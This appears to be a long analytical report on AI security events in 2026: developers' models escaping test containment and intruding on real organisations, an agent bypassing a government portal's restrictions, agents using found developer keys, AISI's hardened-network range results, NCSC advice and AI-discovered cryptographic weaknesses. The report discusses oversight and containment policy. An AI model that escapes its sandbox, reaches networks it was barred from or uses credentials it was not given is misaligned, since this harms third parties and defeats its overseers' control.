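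OpenAI then paused training, testing and any use of its most capable models with tools until 1 October. It abandoned the model involved and planned to train a new one from scratch. On 28 September it also delayed the release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Astra had become more persistent, and OpenAI's head of safety systems said it "didn't quite meet the bar" (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*).

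By then, OpenAI's agents had been involved in several other incidents, according to TechSpot. In June, one agent bypassed restrictions on an Australian government portal for health statistics, and OpenAI did not tell the authorities until September. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached individual patients' records. Other agents used developer keys they found online to get data from the US Census Bureau, but they stole no confidential records.

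The rebuilt containment keeps models in training entirely offline. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment*, published on 23 October, describes how the company set its strongest models to attack the new barriers. The models found new routes to the internet and ways to escape even hardened virtual machines (simulated computers meant to seal a program in). These results justify running such tests and give reason to doubt that any one barrier will hold for long.

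OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, added a central system that can halt a model's output within 35 seconds of an order, given either by a person or automatically by the monitoring. The 35 seconds do not include the time before the order, which accounted for most of the delay in September. The document also requires a review before a model moves from research to use by staff, and another before release.

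Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported on 19 August that Anthropic said its safeguards prevented the kind of misbehaviour that might call for a pause. But Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), published on 31 August, disclosed that the company had paused its hacking tests of unreleased models and, for several weeks, its riskier reinforcement learning.

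Anthropic also asked every outside organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced safeguards to follow new rules:

1. Keep the test offline by default, and check this before each evaluation begins.
2. Confirm that the model can solve the task by legitimate means.
3. State what is off limits as an instruction ("You should not access the internet") and not as a description ("You do not have internet access").
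4. Monitor the run live, and end it if the model goes out of bounds.

The third rule takes very little to follow. In every one of Anthropic's incidents, the testers had told Claude that it had no internet access. When Claude found that it did, it had to explain away their false statement, but they had not ordered it to stay off the internet.

### What governments did

American officials mostly asked questions, and none of their actions required a developer to change how it tests models. A group of Republican state attorneys general asked OpenAI to keep its documents about the Hugging Face intrusion, and the Senate began an investigation. In an August letter to Meta, the Office of Senator Blunt Rochester (2026) called for federal testing standards, containment requirements and a duty to disclose.

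The White House kept to its voluntary approach. At the August meeting about its testing framework, officials told developers that open-weight models would be exempt, according to Reuters. The White House's only direct response to the intrusions was the voluntary accord of 29 September.

Britain announced its response on 12 October. The Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) presents it as "a suite of measures", but these were at very different stages.

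| Measure | Status on 12 October |
|---|---|
| Use the most capable AI models to find and fix flaws in government systems | Decided. Two pilots had dealt with over 1,000 potential flaws, and the government was extending them |
| Test the latest models at AISI | Under way |
| Plan the response to a major incident involving AI agents | Under way at the NCSC and AISI, with no plan published |
| Require reports of serious AI incidents and near misses | "To be considered" |
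| Strengthen the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill against AI risks, including loss of control | The government "will explore" it |
| Support methods of checking developers' claims about their models | Details to follow "in the coming months" |

The government therefore made firm decisions only about its own systems and testing, while any measures that might impose duties on others were still intentions. The AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, told developers they should not release a system if they could not adequately control its risks, but he announced no power to stop them.

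The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, introduced in November 2025, was still before Parliament on 12 October. It would tighten security and reporting duties for organisations that run essential services, such as hospitals and utilities, and for some of their suppliers. As introduced, it would give those organisations 24 hours to send a first notice of a significant incident. Because these duties fall on organisations that suffer an attack, a company whose model attacks someone during a test would have nothing to report. Covering the summer's incidents would require an amendment or a separate rule. The government said it would work out the details with parliamentarians, technical experts and the operators affected.

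The decision to extend AI in cyber defence came three weeks after the NCSC warned about its limits. Martin (2026), in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*, reports on a blog post by Dave Chismon, one of the agency's chief technology officers. Chismon argued that an attacker's tool gets a clear signal when it succeeds and does little harm to the attacker when it fails, whereas a defensive tool that makes a mistake can take down the system it protects. He advised starting with low-risk uses and otherwise improving security "the traditional way".

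The two positions are compatible if the government uses AI mainly to look for flaws and has people approve the fixes, but not if it lets AI agents change live systems on their own, which Chismon said nobody yet knew how to do safely.

### Whether an intrusion should count for more than a test

Governments' responses to the intrusions had no more legal force than their responses to the spring's test results. The US export controls on two Anthropic models, which came in June before any developer had disclosed an intrusion, were stricter than any of the official responses described above. The British measures might eventually affect different groups from the April advice, in which ministers asked possible victims to protect themselves. In October, ministers were considering duties to report what AI systems had done.

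The developers went much further. OpenAI had responded to earlier test results mainly by adding safeguards and vetting customers, but after the intrusions it stopped training twice. Its own systems had been attacked and it could be held responsible for what happened to other people's systems, so it had a direct reason to stop.

There are good reasons to give an intrusion more weight than a test score. A score on a cyber range shows that a model can attack a target it is given. The summer's incidents showed that a model may also choose a real target on its own, so harm no longer requires a malicious user. They also showed that basic techniques work on real organisations, some of which don't notice the intrusion.

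How often this happens depends heavily on the conditions. Anthropic's first review found six harmful runs among 141,006. In AISI's tests, which combined a hard task with open internet access, Mythos 5 acted against real people or organisations in nine of 43 runs (21%). Neither figure is a good estimate of how the model behaves for ordinary users, who use it with safeguards and mostly don't ask it to hack anything.

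In *When AI doesn't know the target is real*, Ross McKerchar of the security company Sophos called the Hugging Face case more of a containment story than an attacker story. He thought defenders could learn little new from the incidents, and argued that long-established security fundamentals still decide the outcome. He is mostly right about the incidents at Irregular, where the models used access that had been left open and then weak or exposed passwords. His argument fits Hugging Face less well, because the models there also found previously unknown flaws, although its defenders did catch them.

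The incidents did little harm, which is a reason for restraint but not for doing nothing, since Anthropic's reruns suggest that this was partly luck. But Anthropic also found that the safeguards on its public model Claude Fable 5 would have blocked its three main incidents, and Martin reported no matching surge in attacks by late September. The incidents therefore support stricter rules for testing and training. They are a much weaker reason to restrict models already released with working safeguards or to place new burdens on ordinary businesses.

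Compulsory reporting looks easiest to justify, because it places little burden on developers and would have helped here. The fault at Irregular affected four developers, and the earliest known case dates from January. If someone had found and reported that case promptly, the other developers might have checked their own tests before the spring.

| Incident | When it happened | When it became public | Delay |
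|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | January | 9 September | About 8 months |
| Other Claude incidents | April onwards | 30 July | Up to 4 months |
| Gemini | May | 18 September | About 4 months |
| OpenAI agent on the Australian portal | June | September | About 3 months |
| OpenAI models at Hugging Face | 11–13 July | 21 July | 8–10 days |
| AISI's tests | 25–28 July | 4 August | 7–10 days |

In both incidents with short delays, a security team noticed the problem within days. In most of the others, the developer did not know for months that it had anything to report. A reporting duty would have shortened Google's seven weeks of silence, but it would not have shortened the delay in Anthropic's January incident unless it also required developers to review their test records. Relying on victims to report would not help either, since the two that Anthropic reached in July learned of the intrusions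 from Anthropic.

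## The December 2026 test on a hardened network and Britain's revised advice

The network that Claude Mythos Preview took over in April had weak security, so nobody knew how a model would do against a better-defended one. On 1 December 2026, AISI reported that two OpenAI models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, had taken over Zero Energy, a hardened simulated network, in every run they completed. On the same day, the NCSC told organisations to reassess their cyber risks and to patch internet-facing systems within hours, rather than the two weeks that Cyber Essentials allows.

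### How AISI built Zero Energy

Zero Energy imitates the network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. AISI spent five months designing, building and securing it. The American security company SpecterOps helped build it and the NCSC helped review its security design, according to Zorz (2026), in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*.

The range has three linked networks, one each for corporate work, management and research. Each has its own accounts and permissions, so an intruder who controls one does not automatically control the others. Staff sign in through a central service, administrators do sensitive work on a dedicated machine, and the systems sign or encrypt their internal traffic. The range also runs automated protection software.

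AISI's earlier ranges contained a deliberately weak route for models to find. Zero Energy does not, so nobody at AISI could be certain beforehand that it had an exploitable route. In its technical report, *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), AISI wrote that it wanted to see whether models could discover a route by themselves in a network whose designers had worked through the likely threats and put the design through a security review.

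In each run, the model started on an attacker's machine with a connection to the network and no login details. It had to gain administrator control of the research network, and AISI gave it no further guidance. The model had no internet access, unlike in AISI's July tests, when agents acted against real people and organisations.

### The results

| Model | Public release (2026) | Runs solved | Median time | Median cost |
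|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | September | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

GPT-6 Astra's twelfth run ended early because of an infrastructure fault. AISI noted that GPT-5.6 Sol might have succeeded with more time, more tokens or different prompts.

Headlines focused on GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run, which took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50. Some compared this with the five months AISI had spent building the range. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out that this compares passing a test with building one, and doesn't show how long human attackers would take. The medians are a better guide. OpenAI released the two Astra models about eleven weeks apart, and the newer one's median run cost roughly three fifths less and took nearly two thirds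 less time.

These costs cover only the use of the model. KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* argues that a median of $168 is unlikely to deter a motivated attacker. That seems right about the cost, but an attacker would also need a version of the model that does not refuse to help, which OpenAI does not sell to the public.

AISI was particularly struck that the models treated the network as a research problem, forming hypotheses, running experiments and building or repairing their own tools. It had not seen this in its ranges before. In April, the main argument for sticking to basic security advice was that AI attackers exploit the same weaknesses as human attackers do. That argument is now weaker for well-secured networks, because removing known weaknesses gives less protection against an attacker that can find new ones.

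Other evidence suggests a more gradual improvement than the jump from no successes to all successes. In Irregular's tests on real software and hardware, GPT-5.6 Sol solved 14% of easy challenges and GPT-6 Astra solved 63%. They solved 17% and 39% of hard challenges respectively, and neither solved any at the top level, "Elite".

In a long attack, small improvements in a model's skills can sharply raise its success rate. Suppose an attack has 30 steps and the model can't recover from a mistake. A model that gets each step right 90% of the time would finish about 4% of its attempts, while one that gets each step right 99% of the time would finish about 74%. These numbers are invented, but real models could also go from almost never finishing a range to usually finishing it without a comparable jump in any single skill.

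### How much twelve out of twelve can prove

GPT-6.2 Astra's twelve successes in a row on Zero Energy don't prove that it would always succeed. But if its true success rate were 70%, it would succeed twelve times in a row only about 1.4% of the time (0.7¹²), so a rate that low is hard to believe.

Statisticians commonly reject a rate if it would produce a result this good less than 5% of the time. The cut-off is the value of *p* for which

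*p*¹² = 0.05, so *p* = 0.05^(1/12) ≈ 0.78.

The test therefore supports a true success rate above about 78%, with 95% confidence. The same calculation gives a lower bound of about 76% for GPT-6 Astra's eleven successes.

The 7% to 65% range given earlier for Mythos Preview on The Last Ones allows for error in both directions. On that stricter basis, GPT-6.2 Astra's lower limit is about 74%. This is still above the top of Mythos Preview's range, and AISI considers Zero Energy a significantly harder network.

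The 78% figure applies only to GPT-6.2 Astra on the Zero Energy network, under AISI's conditions. It is not the chance that the model could break into a given company, because repeating a test on one network shows how reliable the model is there, not how it would perform on others. Even if AISI had picked Zero Energy at random from all hardened networks, which it did not, the network would be a sample of one, and the formula would support only a success rate above 5% across them.

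### How much each condition matters

The test's most important limitation is that Zero Energy had automated protection but no security team, and no person or AI system responded to alarms. The test therefore gives no evidence on whether a model could avoid detection, keep its access or do damage in a live network.

GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours, which would give a competent team most of a day to notice it. Irregular's results suggest that the team would have a fair chance of doing so, since GPT-6 Astra was hardly better than GPT-5.6 Sol at staying unnoticed. But many organisations have nobody watching at night, and the fastest run would have fitted into one night.

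AISI also switched off the models' safeguards. According to Thesis9, OpenAI told The Guardian that AISI had tested a pre-release version and that OpenAI tightened the safeguards for the launch. An ordinary user would have to get harmful requests past those safeguards repeatedly for hours. OpenAI has also worked on safeguards that consider several conversations together, so splitting an attack between conversations may not hide it. The missing safeguards seriously limit how far the finding applies to the risk from GPT-6.2 Astra today, but they matter much less for open-weight models.

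The models began with more access than AISI had intended because a misconfigured router let them reach protected internal services without first breaking into the company's outward-facing machines. They had no login details, but AISI wrote that they effectively started like an intruder who already has a foothold. The test is therefore good evidence of how well the models move through a network, but poor evidence of whether they can break into one from outside. A real attacker may still get a foothold another way, such as through a malicious email. Specialists had built and reviewed this network, so ordinary companies probably make more mistakes of this kind.

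The Australian Signals Directorate wrote in April that Mythos Preview frequently failed when testers had divided the network into segments. Zero Energy had three networks with separate accounts, but two models still reached the research network. Segmentation may no longer delay leading models for long, or the router mistake may simply have undermined it in this test. AISI would need to repeat the test with the router fixed to find out.

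Zero Energy's software was also out of date. Zorz reports that its patches dated from before September 2026, so they were at least ten weeks old when AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra on 10–13 November. A company that left a serious flaw unpatched for that long would fail Cyber Essentials. AISI had also turned off a set of Windows protections, including one that protects login secrets, because they did not work well inside the simulation. The old patches and missing protections made Zero Energy weaker than a well-run company's network. It is unclear how much this helped the models, since they may have relied on weaknesses that no available patch would have fixed.

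The lack of cloud systems probably matters least, because it has opposing effects. AISI wrote that most organisations now rely on cloud services for logins and security tools, so a network without any is unusual. Zero Energy was also small, with no real users or accumulated old systems. A larger network gives an intruder more to search, but also more weaknesses to find.

### Why AISI calls the result a floor

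AISI described its findings as "a floor, not a ceiling". Both Astra models got full marks, so Zero Energy can't measure how much further their abilities go. Better software around the models, a larger budget or a human guiding them could improve the results. AISI did not measure how much the models would help a human attacker.

This is right about the models' skill, since GPT-6.2 Astra can do at least what it did on Zero Energy. But its success rate there is not necessarily a minimum for attacks on real companies. The unintended foothold, old patches and missing defenders all made the task easier, so the rate could be much lower against a well-run company.

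The next version of the range will separately test attacks that start outside the network and attacks that start from an existing foothold inside it. AISI also plans to test other developers' models on Zero Energy. Until it does, the result doesn't show that OpenAI's models are uniquely dangerous, because other developers' models might perform equally well.

Constantin reported that AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote on X: "We expected this range to hold for a lot longer". AISI has repeatedly raised its forecasts this year and sees no evidence that progress is slowing. The range took five months to build and lasted for one round of testing, so measuring the next models will probably require harder ranges, built faster than AISI has managed so far.

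### What the NCSC was saying in November

The NCSC had issued several warnings in the month before the result. Its formal assessment, *Artificial intelligence and cyber intrusion*, draws on classified intelligence and on industry and academic sources, and projects the threat to 2028. In *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026), a chapter of its annual review, the agency judged that AI was unlikely to change what attackers want but "highly likely" to make them faster, more efficient and able to work at a larger scale.

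Martin reported on 3 November that the agency's chief executive, Richard Horne, had said incidents might rise "not because AI has invented new ways to attack us" but because attackers could now find and exploit long-tolerated weaknesses on a huge scale. Developers of the Linux kernel had fixed more than a thousand flaws in a single month. The NCSC's news release *Cyber chief* has a more alarming headline, that Britain faces AI-powered attacks on critical infrastructure within two years. In it, the agency blamed "tech on the cheap" for leaving organisations exposed and called for urgent investment.

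On 24 November, the NCSC wrote that it had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. Martin (2026) writes in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* that organisations in several sectors had reported attackers using software that was made for authorised security testing and lets AI agents do much of the work. The most prominent of these programs, Artex, was reportedly used in an incident at the European Commission. Attackers ran such programs on inexpensive open-weight models or bought access to closed models from illegal resellers.

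This does not necessarily mean that the total number of attacks had increased since the start of the month, because attackers may be using AI for attacks they would otherwise have carried out by hand. The NCSC's statement is still evidence of actual misuse, which the spring's test results could not provide.

The NCSC stressed that the attackers were exploiting no new weaknesses. A week later, AISI reported that models were doing original security research. The difference is largely one of access, since the November attackers had inexpensive models and ready-made tools, while AISI had a leading model with its safeguards off. Defenders would benefit from estimating how long attackers' models will take to match the one AISI used.

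### What the NCSC advised on 1 December

In a post by Peter Haigh on 1 December, the NCSC announced a "major step change" and said that progress in the leading models changes the risk calculation for every organisation. It told organisations that a cyber risk analysis from 2025 or earlier is now probably out of date. *An AI model hacked a hardened test network*, by fromIT, a company that sells security services, reports the same advice. An organisation may have to reconsider risks it had accepted, such as an old server that only a skilled attacker could have broken into.

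KBY Technologies describes three priorities for technical teams:

1. **Systems connected to the internet.** Disconnect whatever doesn't need to be online, and put many of the remaining systems behind a login service or a corporate VPN (a private connection for authorised users). Patch exposed systems "within hours (rather than days)" and monitor them continuously for signs of compromise.
2. **Legacy systems.** If the organisation can't scan, patch or monitor an old internet-facing system, it should plan to replace or remove it. Until then, it should assume that an attacker may already have compromised it.
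3. **Everything else.** Use passkeys, which replace passwords with a secret stored on the user's device, and use multi-factor authentication where passkeys aren't available. Keep tested backups, rehearse the response to incidents and remove unsupported software.

The NCSC thought it "possible – perhaps likely" that the latest models could compromise some British enterprise networks, particularly those that don't meet Cyber Essentials or the more demanding Cyber Assessment Framework. It added that defenders would probably be able to detect such attacks. It also said the test results do not prove that AI can "reliably compromise any hardened organisation today".

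The NCSC's phrase "a proportion" is vague. In the government's 2023 survey, nearly two in five large businesses did not report having all the Cyber Essentials controls. If the NCSC meant those businesses, it was describing a large share of the economy. We can't get a better figure from Zero Energy, because AISI did not design it to represent a typical company.

The NCSC also expects similar ability in open-weight models during 2027. AISI's estimated lag of four to seven months suggests that they could match GPT-6 Astra, released in September, between January and April 2027, and GPT-6.2 Astra between March and June. The real gap may be longer, since AISI found open-weight models further behind on ranges than on puzzles, and Zero Energy is harder than the range it used for that comparison. Still, an organisation that takes "during 2027" to mean the end of the year is being optimistic.

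### Within hours or within 14 days

The current version of Cyber Essentials allows 14 days to patch serious flaws, so even an organisation that took a full day over each patch would be fourteen times as fast as the certificate requires.

The two deadlines are compatible because they cover different sets of systems. The NCSC's new request concerns only internet-facing systems, while the certificate's limit also covers laptops and servers inside the network. An organisation could patch its exposed systems in hours and take up to two weeks over everything else. It would lose its certificate if it missed the 14-day limit, but would face no penalty for ignoring the December advice.

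The NCSC had doubted that a limit shorter than 14 days would be practical, but patching within hours could plausibly work for internet-facing systems. A typical organisation has far fewer of these than laptops, and it will have fewer still if it follows the advice to disconnect whatever doesn't need to be online. Many exposed systems can also update themselves. Where they can't, somebody has to be available at weekends to install a fix, and has to accept the risk that an update will break something.

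Very fast patching would help a lot against the attackers the NCSC described in November, who were exploiting familiar weaknesses. An organisation facing a model that finds a new flaw has to rely on exposing fewer systems and noticing the intruder in time.

### April's advice and December's, line by line

| Subject | April: ministers' letter and AISI | December: NCSC |
|---|---|---|
| Assessing risk | Discuss cyber risk regularly at board level | Treat analyses from 2025 or earlier as probably out of date |
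| Patching | Update regularly; 14 days for serious flaws under Cyber Essentials | Patch internet-facing systems within hours |
| Exposure to the internet | Use firewalls, as Cyber Essentials requires | Disconnect what doesn't need to be online; put much of the rest behind a login service or VPN |
| Legacy systems | No separate step | Replace or remove exposed systems that nobody can scan, patch or monitor |
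| Logging in | Multi-factor authentication, as Cyber Essentials requires | Passkeys first, multi-factor authentication elsewhere |
| Monitoring | Keep comprehensive logs; join the Early Warning service | Monitor exposed systems continuously |
| Backups | Named as a common weakness, but not part of Cyber Essentials | Keep backups and test them |
| Incidents | Rehearse the response | Rehearse the response; be able to isolate and recover exposed systems |

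The NCSC says that none of the December advice is new, and most of it covers the same subjects as before. For example, the NCSC's May warning, *Preparing for a 'vulnerability patch wave'*, had already covered legacy systems. The largest changes are in speed and in what organisations should give up. April's letter advised businesses to protect the systems they had, but the December advice includes taking some of them offline, which may stop a service working for customers or require staff to log in another way.

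Part of the difference comes from the audience. The ministers wrote to business leaders at companies of every size, while the NCSC's three priorities are for technical teams. A small firm without such a team could do some of what the NCSC asks by turning on automatic updates and cancelling services it no longer uses, but most firms that size would need to pay someone else to do continuous monitoring.

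The revised advice also put internet-facing systems first, which Zero Energy only partly supports. Because of the router mistake, AISI learned mostly about what models do further inside the network. The reasons for starting with exposed systems come from other evidence, including the November attacks and OpenAI's own tests, in which Astra broke into a hardened browser. Starting there makes sense because keeping intruders out also stops them from moving through the network.

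The advice on monitoring and isolating systems most closely matches the test result for an attacker who has already got in. A team that could spot GPT-6.2 Astra and cut it off within five hours would have interrupted every one of its runs, provided the model was as visible as the NCSC expects.

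## AI findings about cryptography and the NSA's reported request to pause

On 2 December 2026, the day after the NCSC asked organisations to patch exposed systems within hours, US agencies warned that American AI companies had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography now in use. Fixing these weaknesses will take years. The next day, The New York Times reported that the NSA had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their cryptography research.

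### Why a weak method is harder to fix than a faulty program

Mozilla can fix a flaw in Firefox with one update, but a cryptographic method is mathematics that thousands of products share. Paoletto's *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat* lists bank logins, phone calls, Wi-Fi, cars and electricity grids among the things that depend on cryptography. If the mathematics is weak, so are the products that use it correctly, and no supplier can solve the problem by correcting its own code.

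Elliptic-curve cryptography lets two computers agree on a secret key and lets a website prove its identity. 256-bit curves have long been the default in Chrome, Firefox, Signal and WhatsApp (Wang, 2026, *Did AI rediscover a cryptographic attack NSA had known since 2015?*).

The owner of a key picks a secret number *k* and publishes *Q* = *kP*, where *P* is a publicly known fixed point on the curve and *kP* means adding *P* to itself *k* times using the curve's rule for adding points. A computer can calculate *Q* from *k* almost instantly. Recovering *k* from *Q* on a good 256-bit curve takes about 2¹²⁸ steps with the best published method, but nobody has proved that there is no faster one. Pimpale (2026) warned in September, in *AI Could End Encryption as We Know It*, that public-key encryption depends on shaky assumptions of this kind.

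Cryptographers call a method broken once an attack takes fewer steps than the method is supposed to require, even if nobody has the resources to run it. For an attacker who can do 10¹⁸ steps a second, 2¹²⁸ steps would take about 11 trillion years, 2¹⁰⁰ steps about 40,000 years and 2⁸⁰ steps two weeks. If a method is supposed to require 2¹²⁸ steps, attacks of 2¹⁰⁰ and 2⁸⁰ steps would both break it, but only the second would let a rich attacker recover keys.

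Replacing a cryptographic method is slow because both ends of a connection have to support the new one before anyone can switch off the old one. In 2024, NIST, the US standards agency, published its first post-quantum standards, for methods designed to withstand future quantum computers. Parekh (2026), in *AI’s Math Breakthroughs Knock on Encryption’s Door*, writes that governments have set deadlines for adopting them that run to 2035. Proofs of identity are particularly awkward to replace because, as Valsorda (2026) points out in *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, they are secure only once a system no longer trusts any vulnerable key.

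A new encryption method also can't protect messages that adversaries have already recorded. The NSA warned that adversaries are collecting encrypted data now so that they can decrypt it later.

### What the companies found and what they withheld

Some of the research is public. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes two attacks that researchers found with Claude Mythos Preview and published in July. One significantly weakens HAWK, a signature scheme that NIST was considering as a future standard. The work took the model about 60 hours, according to eSecurity Planet's *Anthropic Says Claude Found New Attacks on HAWK and Reduced-Round AES*. The other speeds up an attack on a simplified version of AES, a widely used cipher. Neither attack affected any system in use.

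On 30 November Anthropic published further work on a quantum attack against lattices, the mathematics behind the new post-quantum standards. The MIT cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser judged that the attack would need resources "of astronomical proportions" to threaten today's systems (Goldwasser, 2026, *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*).

The December warning rests on separate findings, which Anthropic and OpenAI have kept secret. In a joint statement on 5 December (Anthropic, 2026), the companies said their researchers had separately found weaknesses while testing unreleased models. The weaknesses lie in the mathematics and have always existed. The companies wrote that the findings do not affect NIST's post-quantum standards and are not an immediate threat to the public. They had promptly told the US government and consulted it closely on what to disclose and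 when.

The two companies did not name the affected methods or estimate what an attack would cost. They also declined to publish their techniques or the exact dates of their discoveries. They made the discoveries "separately", but did not necessarily find the same weakness.

VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, adds that Google had reported similar but lesser progress. By his account, the companies had not cracked encryption but believed they plausibly could with enough computing power. If so, the government was responding partly to a forecast of what the companies could do.

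### The reported request and the companies' reply

*NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports* (Faisal, 2026) summarises a New York Times report based on unnamed sources. According to that report, the NSA had asked both companies some weeks earlier to stop their cryptography research and limit any further work to a small team coordinating closely with the agency. VandeHei also reported that the Trump administration had asked the companies to pause, and wrote that it was unclear whether all of them had.

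On 8 December the NSA disputed the reports and said it wasn't slowing AI, according to *NSA says it isn't slowing AI* (Barrett, 2026). This may not be a full denial, because an agency could ask for a pause in one branch of mathematics without regarding that as slowing AI.

In mid-November, OpenAI's chief research officer, Mark Chen, had already told researchers to stop using the company's AI on mathematics that might break cryptography, The Information reported. int08h's *Yes, P-256 is probably cooked* (2026) quotes the list of sensitive fields, which included factoring whole numbers, discrete logarithms (the problem of getting from *Q* back to *k*), lattice problems and Boolean satisfiability. Engineers also use Boolean satisfiability, the problem of deciding whether a set of logical conditions can all be true at once, for jobs such as checking chip designs, so a ban on it would affect work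 well beyond code-breaking. It is unclear whether the NSA's request prompted Chen's instruction.

In their joint statement, the companies announced no pause. They had restricted access to the findings and tightened security around their most capable models. They were also strengthening safeguards on commercial and internal models to keep those models from helping develop new attacks on widely used cryptography. Both companies plan to move their own systems to post-quantum methods by the middle of 2027, instead of several years from now.

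They defended the testing itself, saying that they need to know what a model can do before releasing it and that early discovery gives defenders time. But a small team working on closely held findings would fit both this statement and the reported request, so the two sides may disagree less than the headlines suggest.

The June executive order gives the NSA no power to impose a pause. But VandeHei reports that the administration has rejected or pulled back several unreleased models, which he likens to "a secret regulatory regime". A developer may not feel free to refuse a request to pause, as with the order's voluntary review.

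### The case for slowing the research

A tool that finds flaws in ordinary software almost immediately helps the people who fix them. In cryptography, an attack can exist for years before the repair is finished, and every improvement to the attack during that time makes the unrepaired systems less safe.

VandeHei reports that some intelligence officials feared China could steal the work. A pause would reduce that risk, because an attack can't be stolen before someone has worked it out. Developers also largely check their own security, and OpenAI had failed at least twice since July to keep research models off the internet. Containing models is a different problem from stopping spies, but those failures give little reason to rely on the company's containment alone.

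There is also a risk that researchers looking for a harmless result will find a dangerous one without warning. Valsorda notes that attacks only get better, and researchers trying to reduce an attack from 2¹²⁸ steps to 2¹⁰⁰ could find a way to reduce it to 2⁸⁰.

### Goldwasser's case for careful disclosure

Goldwasser agrees with part of this. She welcomes closer coordination between AI companies, security agencies and cryptographers, and she considers responsible disclosure essential when defenders need time to respond. Her objection is to slowing discovery itself. Modern cryptography owes much of its strength to decades of open research in which people tried to break it. She also argues that nobody can assume mathematical discoveries will stay inside one country or a handful of laboratories, so a pause among legitimate researchers wouldn't prevent adversaries from finding the same things.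 (Goldwasser co-founded a company that sells encryption products, as Fortune discloses.)

Her point about rediscovery looks right. Two companies found weaknesses separately within months, which suggests that a third could too. If open-weight models are only months behind in mathematics, as they are in hacking, a pause would give defenders only a few more months for a migration that takes years.

Her point about open research applies less well to this case. The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always Existed* (2026) notes that the companies cite her to defend findings they don't let outsiders see. A government can still learn from secret research that a method is weak, but the public can't have much more confidence in a method that survives it, because outsiders don't know how hard anyone tried to break it.

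The cryptographer Matthew Green, quoted in Willison (2026), made a different argument in July. He thought there "could not be a better time" for AI to get good at breaking cryptography, since the world is already changing methods. If researchers find a flaw in a candidate like HAWK before anyone depends on it, the flaw does little harm, but finding it in 2035 could mean a second migration. This is a strong reason to keep attacking the new methods, but a much weaker reason to keep improving attacks on the old ones, which everyone already plans to abandon.

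### Suitability, necessity and cost

The reported request does better on some parts of the legal test of proportionality than on others.

The requested pause is moderately suitable, and becomes less so the longer rivals have to catch up. It would help against theft if the thief couldn't do the research alone, but it wouldn't prevent independent discovery or remove what the companies already know. It would also have to cover every developer with comparable models. The New York Times named only OpenAI and Anthropic, and leaving out Google would weaken the measure.

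*Necessity.* The measures in the joint statement are milder than a pause and would make one unnecessary if they kept the findings about as safe. Whether they would depends on security arrangements that only the companies and perhaps the NSA can inspect. A narrower pause is also possible. The companies could stop refining attacks on elliptic curves and RSA (an older public-key method) once they knew roughly how weak these were, and keep testing the lattice methods that will replace them. The request as reported covers cryptography research in general, which seems broader than the danger requires, although the small team could in principle continue the useful part.

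Setting aside one line of research would cost the two companies little money, but the public might lose more because the new standards would get less scrutiny just as organisations hurry to adopt them. In *NSA Urging Rapid Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography*, Schneier (2026) was surprised that the NSA advised a rapid transition, because the algorithms are all relatively new. Developers would also know less about their own models before release.

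The small team has its own drawback, because the NSA breaks codes as well as protecting them and would learn of any new attack early. Soghoian (2026), in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, argues that the government's process for deciding whether to disclose flaws favours secrecy and probably doesn't cover attacks on mathematics. Wang suspects that the NSA has known of a weakness in 256-bit curves since 2015. This is speculation, but outsiders can't rule it out, and putting the agency in charge of further research would make the suspicion harder to dispel.

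A short pause on improving attacks against the old methods therefore looks defensible, but the published evidence does not seem to justify a general halt.

### What outsiders can't check

The companies' discovery does not yet strictly count as a capability finding, because they have published neither a result nor the conditions under which they obtained it. On 2 December the NSA and two other agencies wrote that the discoveries posed no "immediate and widespread threat", but in a separate notice that day the NSA called the situation "a significant threat" (reproduced in Tsai, 2026, *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory*). According to The Rupture Brief, Reuters could not immediately reconcile the two statements.

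They may be compatible. The NSA's notice combined the discoveries with existing concerns about quantum computers. Valsorda also suggests that an attack might be barely practical, so few organisations could afford it for now.

Experts have had to infer the rest from hints. Matishak and Martin (2026) report in *Feds* that the NSA told operators in its guidance to find and remove several methods, including some that websites widely use. Valsorda noticed that the guidance excluded the common 256-bit curves, P-256 and Curve25519, but accepted RSA and a larger curve as stopgaps. He inferred that the 256-bit curves were "likely broken or significantly weaker than we thought". Nadim Kobeissi, as summarised by int08h, answered that the NSA had dropped P-256 from its list a decade ago, so leaving it out again is weak evidence of a new attack. Schneier then heard from a source he considered reliable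 that P-256 was broken in the cryptographers' sense.

People who had seen or heard more also disagreed with one another. Matthew Prince, chief executive of the internet company Cloudflare, said he had been briefed, and he advised people to assume that both RSA and elliptic curves were affected. The Financial Times' sources said the findings did not compromise RSA-2048, the standard version. Soghoian understands that the people who know the details have promised to keep them secret. NIST did not name an algorithm in its only statement, on 3 December.

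This silence creates its own problems. An organisation that doesn't know which method is weak can't tell which of its systems to upgrade first. Soghoian fears that organisations will rush their upgrades and take down important systems in the process. Bitcoin relies on elliptic-curve signatures, and on 5 December its price was more than 25% lower than four days earlier. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) describes that day's announcements as a coordinated attempt by the companies and the administration to calm people.

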